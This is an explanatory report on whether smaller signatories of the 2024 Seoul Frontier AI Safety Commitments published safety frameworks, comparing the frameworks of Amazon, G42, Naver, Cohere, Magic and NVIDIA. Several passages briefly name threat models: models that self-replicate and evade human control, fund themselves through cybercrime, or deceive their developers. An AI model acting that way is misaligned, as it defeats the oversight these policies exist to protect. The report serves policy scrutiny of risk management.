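# Whether smaller signatories of the 2024 Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed through

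## What the companies promised in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises by AI companies about how they will handle severe risks from their most capable models. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced them on 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit. This two-day meeting of governments, companies and researchers followed a first summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France was to host in early 2025. A safety framework is a policy on how a company will find, measure and limit severe risks from its models.

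The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists sixteen signatories. Nine are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The other seven are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. The British government added Magic, MiniMax, 01.AI and NVIDIA on 7 February 2025 (MLex, 2025). These four joined three days before the French summit opened in Paris, when their deadline was already close.

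Six of the twenty signatories are the prominent ones: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The other fourteen are the smaller signatories. "Smaller" refers to their standing in frontier AI, since the group includes Amazon, Samsung and NVIDIA, which are among the largest companies in the world.

| Smaller signatory | Home | Main business |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | United States | Retail and cloud computing; also builds its own models |
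| Cohere | Canada | Language models for businesses |
| G42 | United Arab Emirates | Technology group based in Abu Dhabi |
| IBM | United States | Business software and computing |
| Inflection AI | United States | Start-up known for a conversational assistant |
| Mistral AI | France | Language models, many of them free to download |
| Naver | South Korea | Search engine and internet services |
| Samsung Electronics | South Korea | Phones, chips and appliances |
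| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | Research institute behind the Falcon models |
| Zhipu AI | China | Large language models |
| Magic (joined 2025) | United States | AI for writing software |
| MiniMax (joined 2025) | China | Multimodal models and character chatbots |
| 01.AI (joined 2025) | China | Open language models |
| NVIDIA (joined 2025) | United States | Chips for training and running AI |

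### What a safety framework is

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) breaks a typical framework into four parts. First, the company identifies how its models could contribute to a catastrophe, such as a biological attack or a large cyberattack, and sets a threshold for each danger. Second, it describes the tests it will use to judge how close a model is to those thresholds. Third, it matches safeguards to each level of danger, usually with a "red line" at which work must stop. The fourth part covers governance, which is how the company makes sure it follows the framework. There is no universal standard for acceptable risk, so each developer sets its own.

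The first such document was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023). One of its capability thresholds concerned models that could copy themselves and keep themselves running without human help. Anthropic listed tasks that test the basic skills a model would need for this, and set the threshold at a 50% success rate across them. Testers look for warning signs of this ability during training, and a model counts as having an ability if extra work costing less than 1% of the training budget would unlock it. Below the threshold, Anthropic continues its ordinary precautions. Once a model reaches it, Anthropic must protect the model's weights (its trained parameters) well enough that criminals and other non-state attackers are unlikely to steal them. Before release, it must also put the model through intensive red-teaming, in which experts try to make it do harm. If those safeguards are not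 ready, Anthropic promised to pause training or hold back the release.

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, built around a scorecard, in December 2023. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that the company scored each model on dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, both before and after adding safeguards. It could release a model only if the score after safeguards was "medium" or below, and could continue developing it only if that score was "high" or below. Google DeepMind was the third company to publish a framework, on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul announcement. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, described "Critical Capability Levels" and tests meant to give warning before a model reached one. They also wrote that the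 models of the time did not yet pose these risks, and that Google DeepMind aimed to fully implement the framework by early 2025.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) confirms that three of the sixteen original signatories already had detailed policies when they signed. (METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and first proposed policies of this kind.) The Seoul text drew on those three policies, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation. In effect, the summit asked the other thirteen companies to do what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already done. Companies such as Naver and G42 had to start from nothing and had under nine months.

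### The eight paragraphs

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has eight numbered paragraphs grouped under three outcomes. Paragraphs I to V cover the first outcome, that companies identify, assess and manage risks effectively.

Paragraph I commits each company to assessing the risks of its frontier models throughout their life. The commitment to assess them before deployment is unqualified, but assessments before and during training are required only "as appropriate". Each assessment should consider what the model can do, the setting in which people will use it, how well the safeguards work and, where appropriate, results from outside evaluators.

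Paragraph II has the most demanding content requirements. The company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, and monitors how close its models are to them. It should explain how it chose the thresholds, give specific examples of situations that would pose intolerable risk, and take input from "trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate. A note to the text lets a company define a threshold by model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the context of use. Under the same note, it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold, so a bare promise to avoid unacceptable harm would not be enough.

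Paragraph III covers mitigations, such as changes to a model's behaviour and strong security for unreleased weights. Under paragraph IV, the company goes ahead only if it judges that the risk remaining after safeguards is below the threshold, and in the extreme it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls this a strong pre-commitment because it puts prevention ahead of the commercial pressure to release. That is a fair reading of paragraph IV alone, but the company also sets the threshold and judges the remaining risk, so it can set the threshold high enough that it never has to stop. Paragraph V adds a general promise to keep investing in all these measures.

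The second outcome, accountability, has only one paragraph. In paragraph VI, the company promises to adhere to the first five commitments, review its internal governance, and assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to the work. The third outcome is transparency. In paragraph VII, the company promises to publish information on how it is implementing the other commitments. In paragraph VIII, it promises to explain how outsiders such as governments, academics and civil society take part in assessing its risks, the adequacy of its framework and whether it adheres to that framework.

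Without paragraph V, which is too general to check, the text reduces to seven items.

| Item | Paragraph | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | I | Assess each frontier model before release and, as appropriate, before and during training |
| Thresholds | II | State the level at which risk becomes intolerable, with reasons and specific examples |
| Mitigations | III | Say which safeguards will keep risk below the thresholds, including security for weights |
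| Process for breaches | IV | Say what happens at a threshold, up to not developing or deploying the model |
| Accountability | VI | Follow the framework and give people the roles and resources to carry it out |
| Public reporting | VII | Publish information on how it is putting the commitments into practice |
| Outside involvement | VIII | Explain what part, if any, outsiders play in checking risks, framework and adherence |

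The opening passage of the commitments also lists existing good practices that the signatories affirm. These include red-teaming, protecting against insider threats, and publicly reporting what a model can do, where it falls short and which uses are inappropriate. Companies usually publish such reports as a model card, a document released alongside the model.

### One duty with a date

Only one of these duties has a deadline. The signatories promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the summit in France, which *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) dates to 10–11 February 2025. It is easy to check whether a company had published such a document by then, though people can disagree about whether a given document counts as a safety framework.

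The remaining duties have no due date or expiry date and apply again to each frontier model a company builds. A company can meet some of them in writing, since paragraphs II, III and IV commit it to "set out" or "articulate" something. To meet the others, it has to run the assessments, adhere to the framework and hold back any model that is too dangerous. The text describes publication as a way to "demonstrate" responsible conduct, so the framework was meant to be evidence of a practice. A company that published a good framework but did no testing would have met the deadline but broken paragraphs I and VI.

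The grading rubric from Alaga and colleagues separately assesses whether a safety framework would keep risk at an acceptable level if the company followed it, whether the company is likely to follow it, and whether outsiders can verify either point. A company can do well on one and badly on the others, and the date it published its framework doesn't show how well it does on any of them.

The commitments also allow a company to change its framework as the science evolves, provided that it is open about the change and gives its reasons in public updates. A signatory could therefore loosen its thresholds on these terms and still comply with the letter of the commitments, but it would not comply if it quietly dropped its framework or let it lapse.

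### How far the wording binds

The largest gap is in the definition of frontier AI. The commitments apply only to highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Read strictly, this covers only a handful of companies' models at any one time. The text sets no benchmark or computing threshold for deciding which models qualify and names no one to judge, so each company classifies its own. It also does not say when the comparison should be made. A model that equalled the best in the world in May 2024 could fall outside the definition a year later because rivals had improved, even though its capacity for harm had not changed.

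Many of the smaller signatories can defend not following through by saying that their best models trail those of OpenAI or Anthropic, so they have no frontier models to assess and no thresholds to monitor.

The promise to publish, however, applies to the named organisations, not to any particular model. The press release says that the companies "will each publish safety frameworks", exempting only those that had already done so. Frameworks also cover future models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both wrote theirs for abilities that they believed their current systems lacked. A less advanced company can do the same, perhaps briefly, by stating how it would recognise that it was nearing the frontier and what it would do then. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a web page that tracks the signatories' documents, links to a sample framework for "pre-frontier" AI.

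The companies' statements at the time support the same reading. Seven of the smaller signatories contributed to the press release, and none suggested that the commitments might not apply to it. Kiril Evtimov of G42 spoke of "committing to rigorous safety frameworks". In the statement attributed to Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection AI, the company looked forward to discussing "our safety framework" in France. Aidan Gomez of Cohere came closest to a reservation. He welcomed a growing focus on disinformation, data security and bias, and wanted to prioritise the risks most likely to cause problems, whereas the commitments focus on severe risks. The definition is therefore a reasonable defence for running no weapons tests on a modest model, but a poor one for publishing nothing.

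The transparency promises are looser still. Under paragraph VII, a company may withhold information that would increase risk or "divulge sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the societal ...", and the company itself judges what is disproportionate. This exception applies to reports on implementation but not to the duty to publish a framework. The company should still share the withheld details privately with trusted actors such as its home government, but again only "as appropriate", and the public can't know whether it did. Paragraph VIII asks how outsiders are involved "if at all", so a company could comply by writing that they are not. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, an early post on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that the text has nothing specific on models that a company uses internally without releasing them. The post also warned that a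 company could write a basically meaningless policy and people might not notice.

The commitments name no body to receive or check the frameworks, and a company that breaks its word faces no penalty. There was already some reason to doubt such promises. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cited a Politico report from April 2024 that three of the four developers which had agreed at Bletchley to open their models to pre-release government testing had yet to do so. Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory rules, and a spokesperson answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the summit's scientific report, welcomed the commitments but said that regulation would have to accompany them.

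The Seoul text has no provision for independent audits, and outside checking has fallen to researchers who work mostly from public documents. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria and found many of the commitments so vague that an outsider would struggle to determine whether the company had kept them. A later voluntary pledge does include outside checks. In September 2026 six companies agreed a safety plan with the White House that centres on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). NVIDIA was the only smaller Seoul signatory among them.

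## Which companies published by the Paris summit

The AI Action Summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. By that day, eleven of the twenty signatories had published a safety framework, if xAI's unfinished draft counts. NVIDIA became the twelfth by March at the latest. The table lists the six prominent signatories first, then the other ten of the original sixteen, then the four companies that joined on 7 February.

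| Signatory | Document | First published | Status on 10 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | Published |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework | 17 May 2024 | Published |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | 3 February 2025 | Published |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | 8 February 2025 | Published |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | Published |
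| xAI | Risk Management Framework (Draft) | 10 February 2025 | Draft only |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | About 9 February 2025 | Published |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | February 2025, probably 6–8 | Published |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | About 6 February 2025 | Published |
| IBM | Trustworthy AI at scale | 7 February 2025 | Summary of existing governance |
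| Inflection AI | None | – | Nothing published |
| Mistral AI | None | – | Nothing published |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | 2024 | Published |
| Samsung Electronics | AI Safety Framework | By March 2025 | Date unconfirmed; on-device AI only |
| Technology Innovation Institute | None | – | Nothing published |
| Zhipu AI | None | – | Nothing published |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | 2024 | Published |
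| MiniMax | None | – | Nothing published |
| 01.AI | None | – | Nothing published |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | By March 2025 | Date unconfirmed |

### How firm the dates are

Some of these documents are undated, so some dates in the table rely on indirect evidence. The dates for Meta and Microsoft come from Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)*, a saved copy of METR's list of the signatories' frameworks. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta’s Frontier AI Framework* (2025), a commentary from 6 February, also places Meta's release in that week.

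The exact publication day is an inference for three of the smaller signatories. Amazon put no date in its framework, but the file name ends in "final-2-9", which in American notation means 9 February. Cohere's file name includes "february-2025". The web address of G42's document contains a number that corresponds to 6 February 2025 if read as a computer timestamp. These dates fit the order of METR's list, which is chronological wherever a date is known. If the whole list is chronological, Cohere published between G42 and Microsoft, and Magic published between Google DeepMind, which published in May 2024, and Naver, whose framework the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) dates to 2024.

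NVIDIA is the hardest case because the document on its website has no publication date, only the line "Applicable from August 2025". METR listed the document in March 2025, with a link to the same address, so August 2025 must be either the date of a revision or a starting date later than publication. Treating it as the publication date would wrongly suggest that NVIDIA missed the summit by six months.

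It is less clear whether NVIDIA met the deadline. METR lists NVIDIA's document last, after xAI's draft of 10 February. This weakly suggests that NVIDIA published on or after the summit's opening day, but METR may have found the document late. The document, *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope et al., 2025), states that NVIDIA had no frontier models under development. NVIDIA published anyway, which makes it harder for other signatories to argue that a company without a frontier model has nothing to publish.

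### A rush in the last eight days

The original signatories had almost nine months to publish, and most of those that did so published near the end. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published half of METR's twelve frameworks in the last eight days, from 3 to 10 February. IBM released its summary in the same week. Of the thirteen original signatories that had no framework when they signed, only Naver published one in 2024.

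This bunching suggests that the deadline drove publication more than any company's own testing or release plans did. New publishers also stopped appearing after the deadline. In its December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR counted the same twelve companies as in March, though several had revised their frameworks in the meantime.

Magic wrote its policy in 2024 and had already met the publication requirement when it signed the Seoul commitments. Its framework is therefore poor evidence that the commitments changed what companies did.

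### Counting the publishers

METR's list of twelve companies includes Magic and NVIDIA, which were not among the original signatories, so ten of the original sixteen published. Counting the documents from IBM and Samsung, which METR leaves out, changes the totals as shown in the last column of the next table.

| Group | Companies | On METR's list | Adding IBM and Samsung |
|---|---|---|---|
| All signatories | 20 | 12 | 14 |
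| Original signatories | 16 | 10 | 12 |
| Prominent signatories | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Smaller signatories | 14 | 6 | 8 |
| Smaller signatories that signed in 2024 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Smaller signatories that joined in 2025 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

All six prominent signatories published safety frameworks, as did six of the fourteen smaller ones: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver and NVIDIA. If NVIDIA had not published by the opening day, 10 February, only five of the smaller signatories had done so by then.

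Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had frameworks before the Seoul summit, which explains part of the gap between larger and smaller signatories. But the gap remains among companies that had no framework before the summit. Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published a document by the Paris summit, while only four of the ten smaller original signatories did.

Nationality explains which companies published slightly better than money does, though the numbers are small. None of the three Chinese signatories published, and neither did Mistral AI, the only signatory from France, the summit's host. Of the two signatories from the United Arab Emirates, G42 published and the Technology Innovation Institute did not. Lack of money is a weaker explanation, because IBM and Samsung could easily have paid for a full framework, and Magic, a start-up, produced one.

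Other counts agree with METR's. Stelling and colleagues also worked from twelve frameworks. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, counted at least twelve companies that had published or announced a framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reports that eight of twenty signatories, including IBM and Samsung, had not published one. METR names only six companies with no document at all.

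The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), part of a company scorecard, however, lists a published framework for Z.ai, as Zhipu AI is now called. The institute based some of its entries on companies' survey answers. METR is the safer source on this point because it links to each document it counts, and it had none from Zhipu AI.

Only four of the original sixteen signatories had published by December 2024: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Naver. Magic had a policy by then but was not yet a signatory. A mistaken claim that twelve of the sixteen had published by that date has also circulated. According to the November 2025 update, over half of the frameworks it counted were published in 2025, which rules this out. The error may come from METR's total of twelve, which covers twenty companies and appears in an edition dated December 2025.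 Adding IBM and Samsung can bring the count to twelve of the original sixteen, but not for any date in 2024, since IBM, Meta, Microsoft and others published only in February 2025.

### Three borderline documents

IBM's *Trustworthy AI at scale* (2025) has the words "AI Safety and Governance Framework" in its full title. IBM said the document gave more detail on how the company's existing governance supports responsible AI and "aligns with the Seoul commitments' core objectives". METR objects that IBM summarised its existing practices instead of publishing a framework for managing severe risks, as the signatories had promised. A company can have thorough procedures for bias, privacy and data quality without saying what it would do if a model could help someone build a weapon.

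Samsung's document is narrower. METR describes it as an on-device framework, meaning it covers AI running on a phone or appliance. METR does not say why it keeps Samsung off the main list, but the scope is the likely reason, since the most capable general-purpose models run in data centres. A footnote in METR's March 2025 edition lists IBM and Samsung as companies that had published "similar documents" in response to the commitments, so both did more than the six that published nothing.

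METR's line between companies that published a framework and those that did not is blurry. It counts Cohere's framework while noting that Cohere concentrates on risks to its business customers. In March 2025 it also found no capability thresholds in the documents from Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA, although signatories had committed in Seoul to setting thresholds of some kind. A strict reader could therefore exclude some of the smaller signatories that METR includes. METR warns that listing a document does not mean endorsing it. METR is also not a complete outsider, since Amazon thanks it for feedback on Amazon's framework.

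The third borderline document is a draft from xAI (2025), a prominent signatory. Its file date is 10 February, which *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, gives as the deadline. The draft applied only to future models "not currently in development". It named the tests that xAI might use but left the thresholds blank. For a test of practical virology skills, for instance, it gave the limit as "X%", with 15% as an example, and listed expert virologists' score as 22.1%. xAI said it would set the real numbers in a later version.

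METR counted this document but marked it as a draft. xAI had promised an update within three months, and the version without the draft label, xAI (2025), is dated 20 August, more than six months after the summit. Excluding the draft would lower the summit totals to five of the six prominent signatories and nine of the original sixteen, but would not change the totals for the smaller signatories.

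### The Midas Project's grades

Nine days after the summit opened, The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit that monitors AI companies, announced the results of its Seoul Commitment Tracker. The tracker checks each of the original sixteen signatories against the separate components of the commitments, not only on whether it published a document. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F.

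The Midas Project also found that ten of the sixteen had failed to publicly fulfil at least one component. This group only partly overlaps with the ten that published. Meta and xAI belong to both because each published a document that the Midas Project judged incomplete. Mistral AI fell short because it published nothing.

The counts are consistent if the six original signatories missing from METR's list (IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI) all fell short. The other four companies that fell short, including Meta and xAI, must then have published something, and the remaining six would have published and met every component. There were also six F grades, but the announcement does not name the companies that received them.

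Apart from Meta and xAI, eight of the original signatories published: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Cohere, G42 and Naver. If six of these eight met every component, at least two of the last four did, which gives a rough result for the smaller signatories.

The standard for meeting every component was low, however. The Midas Project found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. It credited many of the published policies, naming those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with addressing dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that deceive their developers. The letter grades are one organisation's judgement, and another could grade the same documents differently.

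## What the six published frameworks commit each company to

Of the six smaller signatories on METR's list, Amazon, G42 and Magic name specific dangerous abilities and say what they would do if a model had one. Cohere and NVIDIA mostly describe how they manage the risks of their ordinary products. Naver moved toward Cohere and NVIDIA's approach when it rewrote its framework in July 2026.

In December 2025 METR compared the published frameworks on nine elements. Each of these six companies describes some safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and some way of updating its framework, but they differ on the other elements.

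| Element | Amazon | G42 | Naver (2024) | Cohere | Magic | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Security for model weights | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conditions for halting deployment | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Conditions for halting development | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
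| Timing or frequency of evaluations | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Only G42 has all six. A "yes" means METR found a relevant passage, however weak. A December 2025 copy of METR's list of frameworks shows no revision to any of these documents.

### Amazon

Amazon sets one "Critical Capability Threshold" for each of three dangers.

| Danger | A model reaches the threshold if it could |
|---|---|
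| CBRN weapons | Give expert-level, interactive instruction that lets a non-expert reliably produce and deploy such a weapon |
| Offensive cyber operations | Help a moderately skilled person find new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them |
| Automated AI research | Replace human researchers and fully automate the creation of frontier models that pose severe risks |

A model crosses Amazon's threshold for weapons or cyberattacks only if it provides "material uplift", meaning help beyond what a person could get from public research or existing tools such as internet search. Amazon does not say how much help is material or whether a rival's public chatbot counts as an existing tool. If rival chatbots count, the threshold rises whenever another company releases a more capable model.

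The thresholds are high in other ways too. A model would stay below the weapons threshold if it helped a trained chemist but not a beginner, or if it got a beginner most of the way to a weapon but not reliably all the way.

Amazon promises to test its frontier models during training and before deployment, and to retest a released model before any major update that could meaningfully increase its abilities. It begins with a "maximal capability evaluation", which looks for the limits of what the model can do. Once it has added protections, it runs a "safeguards evaluation" to see whether they are adequate. The methods include automated benchmarks, red-teaming by outside specialists, and uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who have only other resources. Amazon expects that one test will rarely be enough, so it uses judgement to weigh several results together.

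If a model crosses a threshold, the testing team reports to the senior vice-president in charge of the team developing the model, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel. Amazon's senior leadership then reviews the plan for reducing the risk, approves the safeguards and decides whether to release the model. The framework gives the company's board no role. If the safeguards cannot adequately reduce the risk, Amazon promises not to deploy the model until it has found better ones.

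This promise covers only deployment. Amazon does not commit to pausing the training of a dangerous model or to keeping its own staff from using it. The gap matters most for automated AI research, because a company could use such a model to speed up its research, and so create the danger Amazon describes, without releasing it.

The safeguards in Amazon's framework include filtering training data, training the model to behave safely, screening users' inputs and the model's answers, and making the model resistant to harmful retraining by customers. Nearly three of the document's eight pages describe Amazon's existing security, including how long it keeps records of who entered its data centres. Amazon calls these practices a baseline for stronger measures it is still designing, but does not specify what a model above a threshold would need.

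Amazon promises to publish information about its safety evaluation when it launches a frontier model, for instance in a model card. It does not promise to publish scores, or anything about a model it decides not to launch. It also promises to revisit the framework at least once a year. Amazon's report on its Nova 2.0 Lite model, by Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026), still uses the framework and its three dangers, so the company had apparently not changed the main structure as of January 2026.

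### G42

G42 wrote its framework with METR and SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI developers' risk management. The framework covers biological and cyber threats. As METR quotes it, a model reaches the biological threshold if it enables someone with "only introductory biology experience" to develop a biological weapon, or if it helps design new weapons that could do much more damage. The cyber threshold concerns automating powerful attacks in a way that could cause critical damage.

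G42's biological threshold is easier to reach than Amazon's because G42 does not require that a beginner could reliably produce and deploy the weapon. But G42 covers fewer risks. It leaves out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and describes autonomous operation and advanced manipulation only as possible future additions.

G42 promises to evaluate a model throughout its life and has two sets of tiered safeguards. Deployment levels limit misuse by the model's users, while security levels protect the weights and sensitive data from theft.

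| Level | Deployment safeguards | Security safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic safeguards for minimal risks | None beyond the ordinary; the model may suit open release |
| 2 | Live monitoring, filtering of prompts and checks for unusual behaviour | Access controls and simulated attacks; theft should be highly unlikely |
| 3 | Red-teaming, adversarial testing and release in stages | Encryption and access that needs several people's approval; should resist concerted, state-backed theft |
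| 4 | Maximum safeguards for high-stakes models | Maximum security; should resist concerted, state-backed theft |

G42's security levels give it a planned response to rising danger, which Amazon's framework lacks because it sets a single threshold for each danger. However, G42's standard for level 4 is worded almost identically to its standard for level 3, so it is hard to tell what additional protection the most dangerous models would get.

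G42's Frontier AI Governance Board oversees the safety rules, compliance and incident response. Andrew Jackson, the company's chief responsible AI officer, leads it, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern* (2025). Aletihad, another Abu Dhabi newspaper, also names Alexander Trafton, who holds a senior technology post there. The board is therefore a dedicated body but not independent of G42's management. G42's framework sets conditions for halting both deployment and development, while Amazon's sets none for halting development.

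In its announcement of 6 February 2025, G42 (2025) promised independent audits and public transparency, with an external review every year. It plans internal transparency reports and a public one each year. G42's online summary of the framework mentions publishing the annual report but not the auditors' findings. Without those findings, the public would have to rely on G42's account of what the auditors found.

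Much of the framework was still a plan when G42 published it. G42 gave itself six months to set up its governance, basic security and definitions of dangerous capabilities, and another six to expand red-teaming and monitoring. Counted from the announcement, those periods ended in August 2025 and February 2026. G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (October 2025) still lists the framework among the company's policies.

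### Naver

The first version of Naver's framework (Naver, 2024) is dated 17 June 2024, less than four weeks after the Seoul announcement. Its cover lists the company's AI Safety Center as responsible, but Naver founded that centre only in March 2026, so the company must have reissued the file since then. The rules match those on the English web page Naver published on 7 August 2024 (Naver, 2024).

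This version divided severe risks into loss of control and misuse. Naver defined loss of control as AI systems "causing severe disempowerment of the human species". Amazon, G42 and Cohere do not treat this danger as a separate category. Naver aimed to evaluate frontier systems every three months, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold. It suggested training compute as an indicator of performance, but did not say which earlier model to measure the increase from.

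The schedule had two larger gaps. Naver never stated which test result would count as a warning or how it would respond to one. It also applied the three-month cycle only to "frontier AI" and set no evaluation cycle for "hyperscale AI", a less advanced class in its scheme. Naver says in the same document that it built a hyperscale Korean language model. If its own models belonged to that class, the cycle may never have applied to any of them.

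For misuse, Naver classified systems by purpose (general or special) and by need for safety guardrails (low or high). It would release a general-purpose system with a low need and then monitor it, but withhold one with a high need until it had added protections. It would release a special-purpose system only to authorised users if the need was low, and to nobody if the need was high. Naver gave biochemical weapons as an example of a special use. It set no score or test for telling a low need from a high one.

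Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0*, published on 7 July 2026, starts from services, such as search and shopping assistants, rather than models. It sorts risks by who or what they might harm (users, the public or the wider AI service ecosystem) and by what is at stake (life and physical safety, economic value, or freedom from unjust discrimination). The safeguards depend on whether a service falls in a high-impact area under South Korea's AI Basic Act, how widely people will use it and how much harm it could do.

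| | 2024 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Main object | AI models and systems | AI services |
| Severe dangers named | Loss of control; misuse, such as biochemical weapons | None by name |
| Timing of evaluations | Every three months or after a sixfold rise in performance | Before and after launch, depending on the service |
| Strongest response | Do not deploy | Impact assessment before launch and continued evaluation after it |
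| Final decision | Board or its risk management committee | Board or its risk management committee |

Naver's case for the change has some merit, because the company now combines several models, including other companies' models, in one product, and a combination can create risks that no test of a single model would reveal. Lee (2026), in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services*, reported that the company described the new version as an expansion from models to services.

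The new framework also retreats from the subject of the Seoul commitments. It does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, and no part of its grid forbids a launch. Signatories may revise their frameworks if they publicly explain why. Naver explained why it now concentrates on services, but not why it dropped the loss-of-control category or the three-month cycle. Naver now calls the 2024 version a "Beta", a label that appears in neither the 2024 file nor the web page. It has not said whether any of the older rules still apply alongside the new ones.

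Under the new version of Naver's framework, the board or its risk committee still makes the final decision. Service teams carry out the framework, and the AI Safety Center and a risk management group support and supervise them. Naver places the final decision at a higher level than Amazon and Cohere, where executives make it. The board's power is now harder to assess, because Naver does not describe which findings must reach the board or what would require it to stop a launch.

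### Cohere

Cohere announced version 1.0 of its framework (Cohere, 2025) on 11 February, the second day of the Paris summit, though the file was probably online a few days earlier.

Cohere sells to businesses, and its framework concentrates on the risks those customers worry about. It divides risks into malicious use, such as generating malware, and harmful results from ordinary use, such as inaccurate answers. Four worked cases, none involving a weapon, show how Cohere weighs these risks. For example, a model that summarises CVs could discriminate against job applicants, and Cohere rates both the likelihood and the severity as high. It rates the likelihood of someone using a business writing assistant to produce child sexual abuse stories as low and the severity as very high.

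The omission is deliberate. In its announcement, Cohere (2025) wrote that it was "not focused on speculative risks". The framework describes other companies' thresholds for radiological and nuclear weapons, autonomy, self-replication and biological risk, but does not adopt them. Cohere argues that research on whether such abilities will arise and cause real harm is immature and often doesn't explain clearly how the harm would happen. It objects that existing studies of biological risk look at access to information but ignore the other steps an attacker must complete, and that they do not systematically compare language models with other sources such as the internet.

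These criticisms of some of the research were reasonable, but they support better testing more than leaving the danger out. Amazon designed its uplift studies to make the comparison with the internet that Cohere found missing. There was also some evidence of a real danger. METR quotes OpenAI's finding that its deep research system, before safeguards, was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The Seoul text does not exempt severe risks that are hard to measure.

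Cohere's better argument is that an employer can restrict who uses a model and discipline anyone who abuses it, so the same model may be less dangerous inside a bank than in a public chatbot. But Cohere also offers private installations in which it has no access to the customer's data or systems and relies on the customer to watch for misuse.

Cohere's "bright line" for releases is that a new model must show no significant regressions compared with earlier versions. This rule sets no absolute level of acceptable risk. It could also miss a growing danger. If a new model refused harmful requests as often as the old one but gave far more useful answers whenever a refusal failed, a comparison of refusal rates would show no regression.

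Cohere's Chief Scientist, with authority delegated by the chief executive, decides whether a product is safe enough for customers. Stelling and colleagues gave Cohere and G42 25% each for mentioning a role similar to an executive risk officer. The median on this criterion for the twelve frameworks they scored was 0%. Before major releases, independent testers try to break into the software packages that contain Cohere's models. Cohere promises to publish documentation on its models' abilities, limitations and evaluation results, but it does not promise to test for weapons risks, so those results need not cover them.

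### Magic and NVIDIA

Magic's AGI Readiness Policy covers cyberattacks, automated AI research, biological weapons, and models that copy themselves and pay for their own operation through cybercrime. The example thresholds METR quotes from it are unusually concrete. A model would cross the cyber threshold if it cut an expert attacker's cost of finding new software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure at least tenfold. It would also cross the threshold if it gave a malicious computer science student with three months and $1 million of computing a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure.

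Magic starts full dangerous-capability testing when its models score high enough on a coding benchmark. The benchmark suits a company that builds AI for programmers, and a high score is plausibly a sign of risk from cyberattacks and automated AI research. It is a weaker sign of risk from biological weapons, since a model could improve at biology without improving at code.

Magic did not have the full tests ready when it wrote the policy. It committed to developing them, with expert input, before deploying frontier coding models. It also committed to strengthening the protection of its model weights "if and when" it saw evidence that its models were proficient in one of the four areas. Magic therefore promised to complete parts of the policy later, but the policy does include conditions for halting development.

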